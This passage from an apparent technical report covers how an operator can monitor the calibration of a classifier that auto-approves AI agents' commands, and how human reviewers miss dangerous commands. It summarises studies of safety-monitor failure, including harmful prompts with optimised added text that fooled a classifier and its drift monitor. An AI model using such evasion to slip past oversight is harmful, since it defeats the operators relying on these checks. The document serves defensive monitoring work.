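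ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bands. With ten bands of equal width, the first would run from 0% to 10%, with the operator's 5% threshold in the middle. It would contain all the approvals and any escalated requests with scores between 5% and 10%. The reviewed cases in such a band have different weights, and errors on either side of the threshold can cancel. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that binned ECE measures the calibration of a simplified model that gives everything in a band the same score.

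Choosing the bands is awkward with modern language models because they mostly state their confidence as one of a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.2 gave its confidence, from 0 to 100, in its answers to a standard set of exam questions. Most replies clustered on values such as 90, 95 and 100. Going from 10 bands to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value, although the answers and confidence levels were the same.

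Using more bands prevents some of the cancelling but leaves fewer cases in each. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) has a toy example with nine cases, in which going from five bands to ten leaves half of them empty. Bands with equal numbers of cases usually give less biased results than bands of equal width.

Small samples also push ECE upwards, because the formula counts gaps in either direction as positive. In the table's 2% band, the scores are exactly right, but the rejection rate among 30 reviews can be 0% or 3.3% and nothing in between, so the measured gap is always at least 1.3 percentage points. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports simulations with a known true error, in which the number of bands that minimised the bias grew with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration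 Error*, derived upper limits on the bias and the number of bands that minimises those limits.

According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, no estimator of ECE is guaranteed to approach the true value as data accumulate without assumptions about how the true rate varies with the score. An operator who compares ECE from month to month should at least keep the bands and the number of reviews fixed.

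### Calibration intercept and slope

Another approach is to fit a line. The odds of rejection are the chance of rejection divided by the chance of approval, and their logarithm is convenient because it can take any value. The analyst fits:

log-odds of rejection = α + β × log-odds of the score

A calibrated model has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. Analysts usually estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, so that a positive value means the scores are too low overall. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a surgical model that predicts a risk close to 100% for patients whose real risk is 75%, and close to 0% for patients whose real risk is 25%.

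Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, fitted the same kind of line to an image classifier that distinguishes vehicles from animals. On 10,000 test images the slope was only 0.17. Given that slope and the fitted shift, images the classifier scored 99% likely to be vehicles should have scored about 66%.

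The line uses all the verdicts at once, so it needs fewer of them than a diagram with many bands. But it can only describe errors that change smoothly with the score. When the line is fitted to the four bands above, with weighted verdicts and enough data to remove the noise, its intercept is 0.37 if the slope is fixed, and its slope is 0.78 if both are free. The operator would notice that something was wrong and might use the fitted line to correct the scores.

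That correction would raise the new requests' scores from 1% to only 2.6%, so the service would keep approving them. It would also multiply the lowest scores by six, although they were already right.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the verdict:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower values of this measure are better. It is "proper", meaning that no set of scores can do better on average than the true probabilities. Because people review only some requests, the operator weights each squared difference by 1/q, as before.

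If requests in the same band share a score, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the score and the rejection rate in each band. Resolution is the average squared gap between each band's rejection rate and the overall rate, so it is higher when the model better separates good requests from bad ones. Uncertainty is the overall rejection rate times one minus that rate, and it doesn't depend on the model.

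In the running example, the Brier score rises from 0.0071 to 0.0099 after the drift. Nearly all of the rise comes from the uncertainty term, which goes from 0.0096 to 0.0125 because bad requests have become more common. Miscalibration adds only 0.0004, and better resolution cancels that out. An operator who watched only the total would see it change but couldn't tell whether the scores had become miscalibrated. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* warns that the Brier score measures calibration poorly for rare outcomes.

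### Why ranking can hold steady

Developers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad request has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but doctors following the model would then advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. If the approval model's scores were divided by 100, none would reach 5% and all 103,000 requests would go through.

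The new kind of bad request has a similar effect. At 1%, these requests still rank above about 95% of the good ones. With the four bands, AUROC falls from 0.977 to 0.968, a drop few people would find alarming. But if a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false block, as in the earlier example, the day's harm rises from the equivalent of 4,000 false blocks to 9,700.

### Evidence from medicine

Hospitals often learn what happened to patients regardless of what a model predicted, so medical researchers can track calibration over many years without the model affecting which cases get labels. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) is an influential early study. It built seven models of patients' risk of developing kidney injury in hospital, using 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals,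 then tested each model on data from the following nine years.

All seven models continued to rank patients well but overestimated their risk. The overestimation grew over time for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the machine-learning models. Davis and colleagues linked it strongly to changes in the rate of kidney injury. Where the relationship between patients' characteristics and the outcome changed, calibration diverged between the types of model.

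Davis and colleagues also built seven models of hospital mortality from 2006 admissions. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis covering both outcomes, attributes some of the drift in the mortality models to changes in the mix of patients. These changes had less effect on random forests, neural networks and one form of penalised regression.

Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in dental health. In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, they trained a model on a US telephone survey from 2016 to predict who had lost six or more teeth, then tested it unchanged on later rounds. The five rounds had 2,176,039 respondents in total. The researchers used the survey's weights throughout because some kinds of people are more likely to be sampled than others.

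| Measure | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with severe tooth loss | 20.2% | 16.3% |
| AUROC | 0.864 | 0.850 |
| Observed over expected | 1.006 | 0.789 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.010 | −0.365 |
| ECE | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Brier score | 0.0936 | 0.0896 |

By 2024 the model predicted about 27% more cases than there were, and its ECE was five times as high, yet its Brier score had improved. This can happen because the Brier score includes an uncertainty term, which fell from about 0.161 to 0.136 as prevalence fell from 20.2% to 16.3%. That drop is more than enough to hide the worse calibration.

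Evidence from models in daily use is scarcer. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

| System | AUROC: validation, first six months, later | Slope: validation, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A: patient deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
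| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: imaging | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the calibration slope fell clearly in the first six months, while the change in AUROC was within the margin of error. But AUROC fell later, and it fell most in system D. So AUROC doesn't always stay steady when calibration fails, and may just fall later. Kopanitsa anonymised the systems, so outsiders can't easily check the results. Staff also acted on the predictions, and a successful warning can prevent the event it predicted, which makes the model seem to overestimate risk.

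A model can lose calibration without becoming less useful in practice. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* covers models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium in several hospitals. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but when the researchers weighed the benefits of correct warnings against the harms of false ones, the models were as useful as before.

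Most of these medical models drifted towards overestimating risk. In an approval service, this drift would be fairly easy to notice, because reviewers would approve more of the escalated cases. Underestimated risk is harder to notice, because the affected requests never reach reviewers.

### When only the share of bad requests changes

Davis and colleagues' finding about event rates has a simple mathematical explanation. Let p be the share of bad requests when the developers trained the model. Let L(x) be how many times more likely a request with features x is among bad requests than among good ones. By Bayes' rule, a calibrated score s satisfies:

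s / (1 − s) = p / (1 − p) × L(x)

Under label shift, the share changes to p′ but L(x) stays the same, so the correct new score s′ satisfies:

s′ / (1 − s′) = s / (1 − s) × [p′ / (1 − p′)] / [p / (1 − p)]

If the share rises from 1% to 3%, the last factor is (0.03/0.97) / (0.01/0.99), or about 3.06. A score of 50% has odds of 1, so the new odds are 3.06 and the correct score is 3.06/4.06, or about 75%. A request that scored 5% should now score about 14%.

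An operator who knows the new share can easily correct for it by multiplying the odds of every score by 3.06, or by leaving the scores alone and lowering the threshold from 5% to about 1.7%. Multiplying the odds by 3.06 adds 1.12 to the log-odds, so the calibration intercept changes but the slope stays at 1 and the ranking stays the same.

*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a Chinese study of Kawasaki disease, provides a clinical example of miscalibration. Its model predicts dangerous swelling of the coronary arteries, which affected 2.4% of patients in the Suzhou cohort and 9.7% in the Fuzhou cohort. The researchers attributed the miscalibration to this difference and adjusted only the model's intercept.

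An operator can check this explanation. If only the share of bad requests has changed, the odds of rejection should rise by the same factor in every band. In the running example, they rise 16-fold in the 1% band and not at all in the others. The overall share of bad requests rises from 0.97% to 1.26%, and correcting for that would raise the estimate for the new requests from 1% to only 1.3%.

The tooth-loss study doesn't fit perfectly either. The fall in prevalence alone would have lowered the intercept by about 0.26, but the intercept fell by 0.37. Lam and colleagues found that the relationship between smoking and predicted tooth loss had also changed. The relationship with income may have changed too, but the evidence for that is weaker.

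### When the standard of approval changes

Suppose instead that the company bans sharing code through public websites, as in the earlier example of concept drift, and that 2,090 more requests a day should now be rejected. The share of bad requests again rises from about 1% to 3%. An operator who knew only the overall share might apply the same correction.

If the model scores these requests at 0.1%, the correction raises them to 0.3% and the service still approves them all. The correction also raises the 3,000 requests in the 2% band to 5.9%, which sends them to reviewers. The queue doubles, and the extra 3,000 reviews catch only the 60 bad requests in that band.

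No other adjustment of the scores can fix this, because any correction based on the score alone gives requests with the same old score the same new one. For example, a request to share code and a request to read a log file may both have scored 0.1% under the old rule, but now the first should score close to 100% and the second should stay at 0.1%. The model needs new information about the requests themselves, which the operator can supply by writing the ban into a separate rule or by retraining on verdicts that reviewers gave after the change.

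Older verdicts on code sharing are now wrong, and an operator who keeps using them will make the model look better than it is. Each verdict therefore needs a record of the rules the reviewer applied. A calibration measure can't distinguish a new rule from a new kind of attack, because both cause more rejections than expected.

### Calibration within groups and near the threshold

A model can also be calibrated in every score band and still be wrong about particular groups. Suppose the operator noticed the 13.9% rejection rate in the 1% band and gave every request in it a score of 13.9%. All four points on the reliability diagram would then lie on the diagonal. But the band contains 2,000 familiar requests, of which about 1% are bad, and 300 new ones, which are all bad. Both groups would have the same score, so the service would escalate all 2,300 requests every day.

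Splitting the requests by tool would show the difference quickly. Of the 300 new requests, people review about three a day and reject every one they review. If the 1% scores were right, the chance of three rejections in three reviews would be one in a million. Even if the operator had checked 1,000 groups, the chance of seeing this in at least one of them would be at most about one in a thousand. Without the split, the same reviews gave an O/E interval that barely excluded 1.

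This works so well because everything in the group is bad and the operator happened to split by the right feature. Milder failures take longer to find. If people review ten of a customer's 1,000 daily approvals and the customer's miss rate rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, they will find a miss about once every 25 days. The operator may also not think to check the relevant group until someone has seen a few of its misses.

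Calibration errors matter most when they change a decision. If requests scored at 30% actually have a 40% chance of rejection, the service escalates them either way. If requests scored at 4.5% have a 13.5% chance, the service approves them when it should escalate them. If the two groups are the same size, ECE gives the second error less weight than the first, because the gap is 9 percentage points instead of 10.

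The operator also has far less evidence below the threshold than above it. Suppose 200 requests a day score between 4% and 5%. At a review rate of 1%, people check two of them a day, and if the scores are right, they will find a miss about once every 11 days. But they review every request that scores between 5% and 6%. If they reject 15% of those, the scores just below the threshold are probably too low too. This inference assumes that errors change gradually with the score, so the operator couldn't have used it to find the new requests that scored 1%.

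An operator with too few labels to check calibration near the threshold can still use the model for some purposes. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, an appraisal of AI for antibiotic resistance, describes two uses for an uncalibrated model that ranks cases well. Such a model can put cases in order for human review, or run at a fixed threshold whose error rates have been measured on outside data. It can't support a threshold chosen on the assumption that a score of 30% means a 30% risk, and the approval service's 5% threshold depends on that kind of assumption.

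## When the reviewers' own verdicts are unreliable

All these measures of calibration treat the reviewer's verdict as the truth. If a reviewer approves a request that the model should have rejected, the operator counts the model's miss as a correct approval. If a reviewer rejects a harmless request that the model approved, the operator wrongly counts a miss. If reviewers get tired or start to apply a different standard, the model's measured error rate changes without any change in the model.

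Two rates describe how reliable a reviewer is. Sensitivity is the share of bad requests the reviewer rejects, and specificity is the share of good requests they approve.

### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic measured people's sensitivity before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

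Anthropic reports the totals and the two counts where person and classifier disagreed, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. People's block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

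The software developer Simon Willison noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. Those 116 commands are the ones relevant to monitoring, because people who check automatic approvals see only what the classifier allowed. Testers blocked six of them, or 5% (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 11%), compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. People and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, and the testers' overall block rate of 13.6% probably overstates how many of this classifier's misses such reviewers would find. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so one or two that looked harmless could explain the overlap.

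The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to support a decision it had made. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have worked differently from the start. Most importantly, the testers were trying to finish a coding task and the prompts interrupted them. Someone whose job is to audit a sample of approvals would presumably do better, but the study doesn't show how much better.

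Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because a model graded the sessions and because people who choose auto mode may do different work.

### Other measurements of human review

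People did much better in a shorter experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people without software backgrounds approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Participants blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that went beyond the assigned task and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. But the actions that overreached made up more than a third of the total, and participants had nothing to do except judge actions.

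Sensitivity also depended heavily on the action. Participants blocked 79% of attempts to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of calls to the airport to confirm a flight.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the built-in checks didn't catch the fault, participants found and fixed it in 28 of 71 cases (39%). The instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. Relying on passing checks in this way is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement instead of looking for independent evidence.

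Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they were right. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, so an operator could learn more from how long reviewers take than from how confident they are.

### When bad cases are rare

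Another difficulty for auditors of automatic approvals is that nearly everything they see is fine. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, though their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. The smallest studies had the largest effects, so the average effect may be too high.

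Most of these experiments used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, but the service's misses make up 0.4% of approvals even after the drift. That is close to the rate in breast screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four cancers per 1,000 women. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, radiologists miss up to 30% of rare targets and baggage screeners up to 95%. These figures are only a warning, because reading a command is a different task from searching an image.

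Reviewers' standards can also become stricter. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment in which people sorted coloured dots into blue and purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue. Feedback seems to determine which way standards shift. People who are told after each case whether they were right become more reluctant to report rare targets, while people who aren't told may widen their definition of a target. Auditors rarely get feedback, so they might gradually start rejecting requests they used to approve.

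The order in which reviewers work may also affect their verdicts. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, found that the share of diseased cases in one batch affected people's decisions in the next. At the approval service, 30% of escalated requests are bad, so a reviewer who moves from that queue to a sample of approvals may judge the sample differently from someone who starts with it.

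### Correcting for imperfect reviewers

If the operator knows the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, a simple formula gives the rate of rejections they will report:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts the misses that reviewers find, and the second counts the good requests that they wrongly reject. For the service's approvals:

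| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed before drift (true rate 0.1%) | Observed after drift (true rate 0.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 17% | 100% | 0.017% | 0.068% |
| 13.6% | 100% | 0.014% | 0.054% |
| 5% | 100% | 0.005% | 0.020% |
| 13.6% | 99% | 1.01% | 1.05% |

Reviewers who catch 13.6% of misses would report the drifted model's miss rate as about 0.05%, which is half the true rate before the drift. If the share they catch falls from 17% to 5% while the model stays the same, the observed miss rate falls by 71% and the model appears to have improved. If the drift and the loss of attention happen together, the observed rate rises only from 0.017% to 0.020%, even though the true rate has quadrupled.

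A few wrong rejections distort the results even more. At 99% specificity, reviewers who check 1,000 approvals a day wrongly reject about ten. Each day's sample contains only four real misses, and at 13.6% sensitivity the reviewers find one about every two days. If each sampled rejection stands for 100 requests, the ratio of observed to expected rejections would be about 1.9 before the drift and 1.95 after it, instead of 1.0 and 1.3.

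Rearranging the formula gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 1.05%, this is (0.0105 − 0.01) / 0.126, or 0.4%. So the correction works when the inputs are exact, but it also magnifies any error in them. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance when sensitivity and specificity are known:

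variance = observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / (n × J²), where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

With perfect reviewers and n = 1,000, the standard error of the miss rate is 0.2 percentage points. With J = 0.126, it is 2.6 points, which is too large to measure a rate of 0.4%. The operator would need 164 times as many reviews to match the precision of perfect reviewers.

On about 40% of days, reviewers would reject fewer than ten of the 1,000 approvals, so the corrected rate would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero. That is reasonable for a single estimate, but an operator who did it every day and averaged the results would get about 1.2%, three times the true rate. Pooling the days and correcting once would be better.

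Reviewers who never reject anything cause a different problem. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated checker reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23, and the correction couldn't recover any of them.

In practice, the operator also has to estimate sensitivity and specificity, which adds uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues work through a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four-fifths of the variance arises because specificity was estimated from only 32 people known not to have HIV, and surveying more women would not remove that part.

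The correction also assumes that reviewers are as reliable now as when the operator tested them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that an outdated estimate of a judge's error rates produces a bias proportional to 1/J. If the operator believes specificity is 99% when it has fallen to 98.5%, the corrected miss rate would be 4.4% instead of 0.4%.

Reviewers' reliability also varies by type of case. *From Alarms to Probabilities* studies people who check alarms from industrial machinery. On a test set of the hardest cases, they wrongly confirmed 57.9% of false alarms, so the researchers used a separate range of error rates for each group of cases. The approval service should likewise correct for reviewer error separately in escalated requests and sampled approvals.

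### Planting cases with known answers

The operator can measure reviewers' sensitivity by mixing known bad requests, either newly written or reused, into the sample and counting how many they reject. Using real misses would take too long, because careful reviewers would have to read 25,000 approvals to collect 100 of them. With 20 planted cases a day, reviewers with 17% sensitivity would reject about 24 of the week's 140, and reviewers with 5% sensitivity would reject seven.

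Airports in many countries occasionally insert an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and tell the screener afterwards that it was artificial. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that American screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must attend further training.

Planted cases can also make people more alert. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls, where one display in ten contained a T. Adding planted targets with feedback helped the students find more of the real ones without more false alarms. In another experiment, students looked for both T and O, and those who saw planted cases of only one letter got no better at finding the other.

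This is a serious limitation for drift detection because the operator can plant only the kinds of bad request that somebody has thought of, while the drift in the running example involves a kind nobody has seen. The measured sensitivity will therefore overstate the sensitivity to the requests that matter most, as the 5% and 15% in Anthropic's study suggest.

Planting 20 cases adds only 2% to the work of checking 1,000 approvals, and the operator has to leave them out of the miss count. Planted cases may also make reviewers more likely to reject any case. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared planted cases with double reading at the same total workload. In their laboratory task, planted cases raised the share of displays with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they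 had become better at telling displays with a target from those without. Only 13 or 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment.

An easier way to increase the proportion of bad requests that reviewers see is to shuffle the 1,000 sampled approvals in with the 3,000 escalated requests. This raises the proportion from 0.4% to 22.6%. If the interface also hides the scores, reviewers can't tell which requests the model approved, so they can't defer to it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed an automated judge's verdict on its labelling form, and acknowledges that this makes people more likely to agree with the judge.

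### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers who each catch 13.6% of misses would together catch 25% if their errors were independent, but they usually aren't. Chen and Howe cite earlier experiments in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets. Counting a request as bad whenever either reviewer rejects it also doubles the wrong rejections, from about ten a day to 20.

In breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each image separately, and a third decides when they disagree. Doing the same in the approval service would add 1,000 reviews a day and produce about 21 disagreements to settle. It would not catch the misses that both reviewers approve, which would be about three of the four in the day's sample.

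A design that takes less reviewer time keeps one reviewer per request and sends only the rejections, about ten or eleven a day, to a second, more careful person. If the second person overturns 99% of the wrong rejections and upholds the correct ones, specificity rises from 99% to 99.99%. The operator would then need about nine times as many reviews as with perfect reviewers, instead of 164 times as many. Sensitivity is still 13.6%, so the operator also needs planted cases to measure it.

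Second reviews use time that people could spend on other requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each additional request also reduces the attention left for the rest, although its results come from modelling, not from observing people at work. If doubling the number of checks halved reviewers' sensitivity, they would find no more misses than before. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving people between tasks to prevent fatigue, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when a request is approved.

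### Reviewing old cases again

When the rejection rate changes, the operator needs to know whether the model, the requests or the reviewers changed. A fixed set of old requests helps to distinguish these causes. The operator mixes a few into each week's reviews without marking them, and also runs the current model on the whole set.

| What the operator sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model's scores on the old set change | The model has changed |
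| Reviewers' verdicts on the old set change | The reviewers' standard or attention has changed |
| Neither changes, but reviewers reject more of today's approvals | The requests have changed |

Reviewers' verdicts can change for more than one reason at once. If the verdicts change only for one kind of request, such as code pushed to a project's main branch, the likely cause is a new rule. If reviewers approve more of everything, including planted cases that should be rejected under any rule, they are probably paying less attention.

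The first verdicts on the old set make a poor baseline. At 99% specificity and 13.6% sensitivity, about 95% of the sampled approvals that reviewers reject are fine. Most of these would pass a second review even if nobody's standard had changed, so the reviewers would seem to have become lenient. The operator should have people review the set again soon after building it, and compare later verdicts with that second round.

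Because people judge the same requests each time, only the verdicts that change help show whether the standard has moved. Suppose 15 requests go from rejected to approved and five go the other way. If the standard hasn't moved, the chance of a split at least that uneven is about 4%. The set becomes less useful over time, since reviewers may start to recognise the requests and it contains no new kinds of request.

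### Quick verdicts and considered ones

All of this assumes that there is a right answer that reviewers can miss. The scores are meant to predict careful verdicts, but most verdicts organisations collect are quick.

The choice of reference verdicts can reverse an evaluation. In Anthropic's study, the classifier and the testers disagreed on 806 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, so the classifier was wrong 77% of the time when measured against the testers' verdicts. By the same measure, a program that approved everything would have been right 86% of the time. A model trained to imitate those verdicts would learn to approve dangerous commands, and a calibration check against more verdicts of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

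Some recorded approvals involve no judgement. According to Anthropic, 48% of active command-line users as of June 2026 had set a rule that let Claude run essentially any shell command without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

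The considered verdict isn't always the better target, though. Yan classified the call to the airport as overreach because the task didn't mention it, but 30 of 34 participants approved it. They may have been careless, or they may have wanted the call. An outside expert with plenty of time can judge whether a command is dangerous, but often knows less than the user about what the user would accept. The operator could later explain the consequences to some of the people who made quick decisions and ask them to reconsider. If they stand by their approval and the request harms nobody else, it makes little sense to count the approval as a miss.

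For dangerous requests, the considered verdict is clearly the right standard, and using it may not take more reviewer time. Suppose a careful review takes five times as long as a quick one and catches 80% of misses instead of 13.6%. Reviewers could do 200 careful reviews in the time 1,000 quick ones take. After the drift, they would find 0.64 misses a day instead of 0.54, and at the same specificity they would wrongly reject two good requests instead of ten. The 80% is an assumption that the operator would have to test with planted cases.

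## Warning signs that need no human labels

Human verdicts are scarce and sometimes wrong, but the approval service records the content and score of all 103,000 requests a day. An operator can monitor these records continuously without using reviewer time. They can compare new traffic with old, estimate errors from the model's confidence, check for disagreement between models, or train a second model to predict the first one's errors.

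### Comparing new traffic with old

The simplest method takes a reference sample from a period when the model worked well and tests whether recent traffic differs from it. The operator can compare the requests themselves, such as how often each tool appears, or only their scores. For scores, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For every value v, it takes the share of recent scores at or below v and the share of reference scores at or below v, and then finds the largest gap:

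D = max over v of |F_recent(v) − F_reference(v)|

The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a drift monitor on four classifiers that flag harmful prompts to language models. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, mostly harmful ones such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The monitor compared the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with its first 100 or 200 in the stream. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams with no change, recorded the largest gap between the two sets of scores in each stream, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those gaps.

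In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the alarm came after the change and a matching unchanged stream triggered no alarm. The other 106 runs failed because the alarm came too early or the unchanged stream also triggered one. The false-alarm rate ranged from 2% to 10%, depending on the classifier. With a window of 100 scores, detection took 39.7 prompts on average.

These changes were much larger than the one in the running example, where the new kind of bad request makes up 0.3% of the service's traffic. Leong's streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones in a single step. In a simulation with smaller changes, the KS test detected 80% of the changes only when about 20% of prompts were of the new kind. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed 4%, but Leong's two runs on more varied traffic gave different false alarm rates for it.

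The drift changes the service's score distribution only slightly. The number of requests scoring 1% rises from 2,000 to 2,300 a day, if the harmless requests that disappeared had scored 0.02%. The largest gap between the two distributions is then 300/103,000, or 0.0029. A KS test comparing one full day with another raises an alarm at the 5% level only if the gap is at least about 1.36 × √(2/103,000), or 0.006. The operator would have to compare four days of traffic with four earlier days to have roughly an even chance of an alarm.

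Counting the requests that score about 1% works better. If requests arrive independently, the daily count normally varies by about 44 around 2,000, so a count of 2,300 would stand out on the first day. But the operator doesn't know in advance which band to count, and watching many bands produces more false alarms. Real traffic also varies more than this, for example between weekdays and weekends.

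Harmless variety in traffic can cause many false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform benign prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the KS test's false-alarm rate on one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. For long deployments, Leong recommends updating the reference sample as traffic changes, but sufficiently gradual harmful drift could then become part of the reference too.

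The monitor can also fail to raise an alarm when it should. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts with added text optimised to make one classifier score them as safe. The monitor on that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs. A different classifier gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for ordinary prompts, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. The runs reused the same 22 prompts, and the software had cut the added text off four of them, so these counts don't give reliable detection rates. They do show that a test on scores can't detect harmful requests whose scores look like those of ordinary ones.

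A test on the requests may still detect changes that don't show up in the scores. Leong also compared the classifiers' internal representations of the prompts, and this test flagged all 120 changed streams as soon as it had a full window of new prompts. But neither this test nor a test on the scores measures harm, and in US census data similar shifts in the inputs can raise a model's error or lower it.

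### Estimating errors from the model's own confidence

A calibrated model's scores already contain an estimate of its error rate. For n approved requests with scores sᵢ:

estimated miss rate = (1/n) Σ sᵢ

The formula follows from the definition of calibration. This method is usually called average confidence, because the model's confidence in an approval is 1 − s and the average of these values estimates its accuracy. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that the estimate is right on average and approaches the true value as the number of cases grows, if the scores stay calibrated on the new traffic.

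They also derive confidence intervals. If the scores are correct and the cases independent, the number of misses has a variance of Σ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ). After the drift in the running example, the estimate is 103 misses and the variance is about 100, so the 95% interval is roughly 83 to 123. The true number is 400. The interval only accounts for chance, but the error comes from the scores. More traffic would therefore narrow the interval relative to the estimate without correcting the error.

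The method is circular here because it relies on the same scores that the service uses to approve requests. The model scores the new requests at 1%, so the service approves them and the estimate counts each one as 1% of a miss. Any request that the model confidently gets wrong therefore adds almost nothing to the estimated error.

Two more complex methods have the same weakness. Average thresholded confidence uses labelled data to find a confidence threshold below which the share of cases equals the model's error rate. It then estimates the error rate on new cases as the share that fall below that threshold. For the approval service, the threshold would separate out the 100 least confident approvals, which all score 2% or more. The new requests score 1%, so the estimate would stay at 0.1%. Difference of confidences measures how far average confidence has fallen and uses artificially altered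 data to learn how such falls relate to accuracy. Here, average confidence falls by only 0.003 percentage points.

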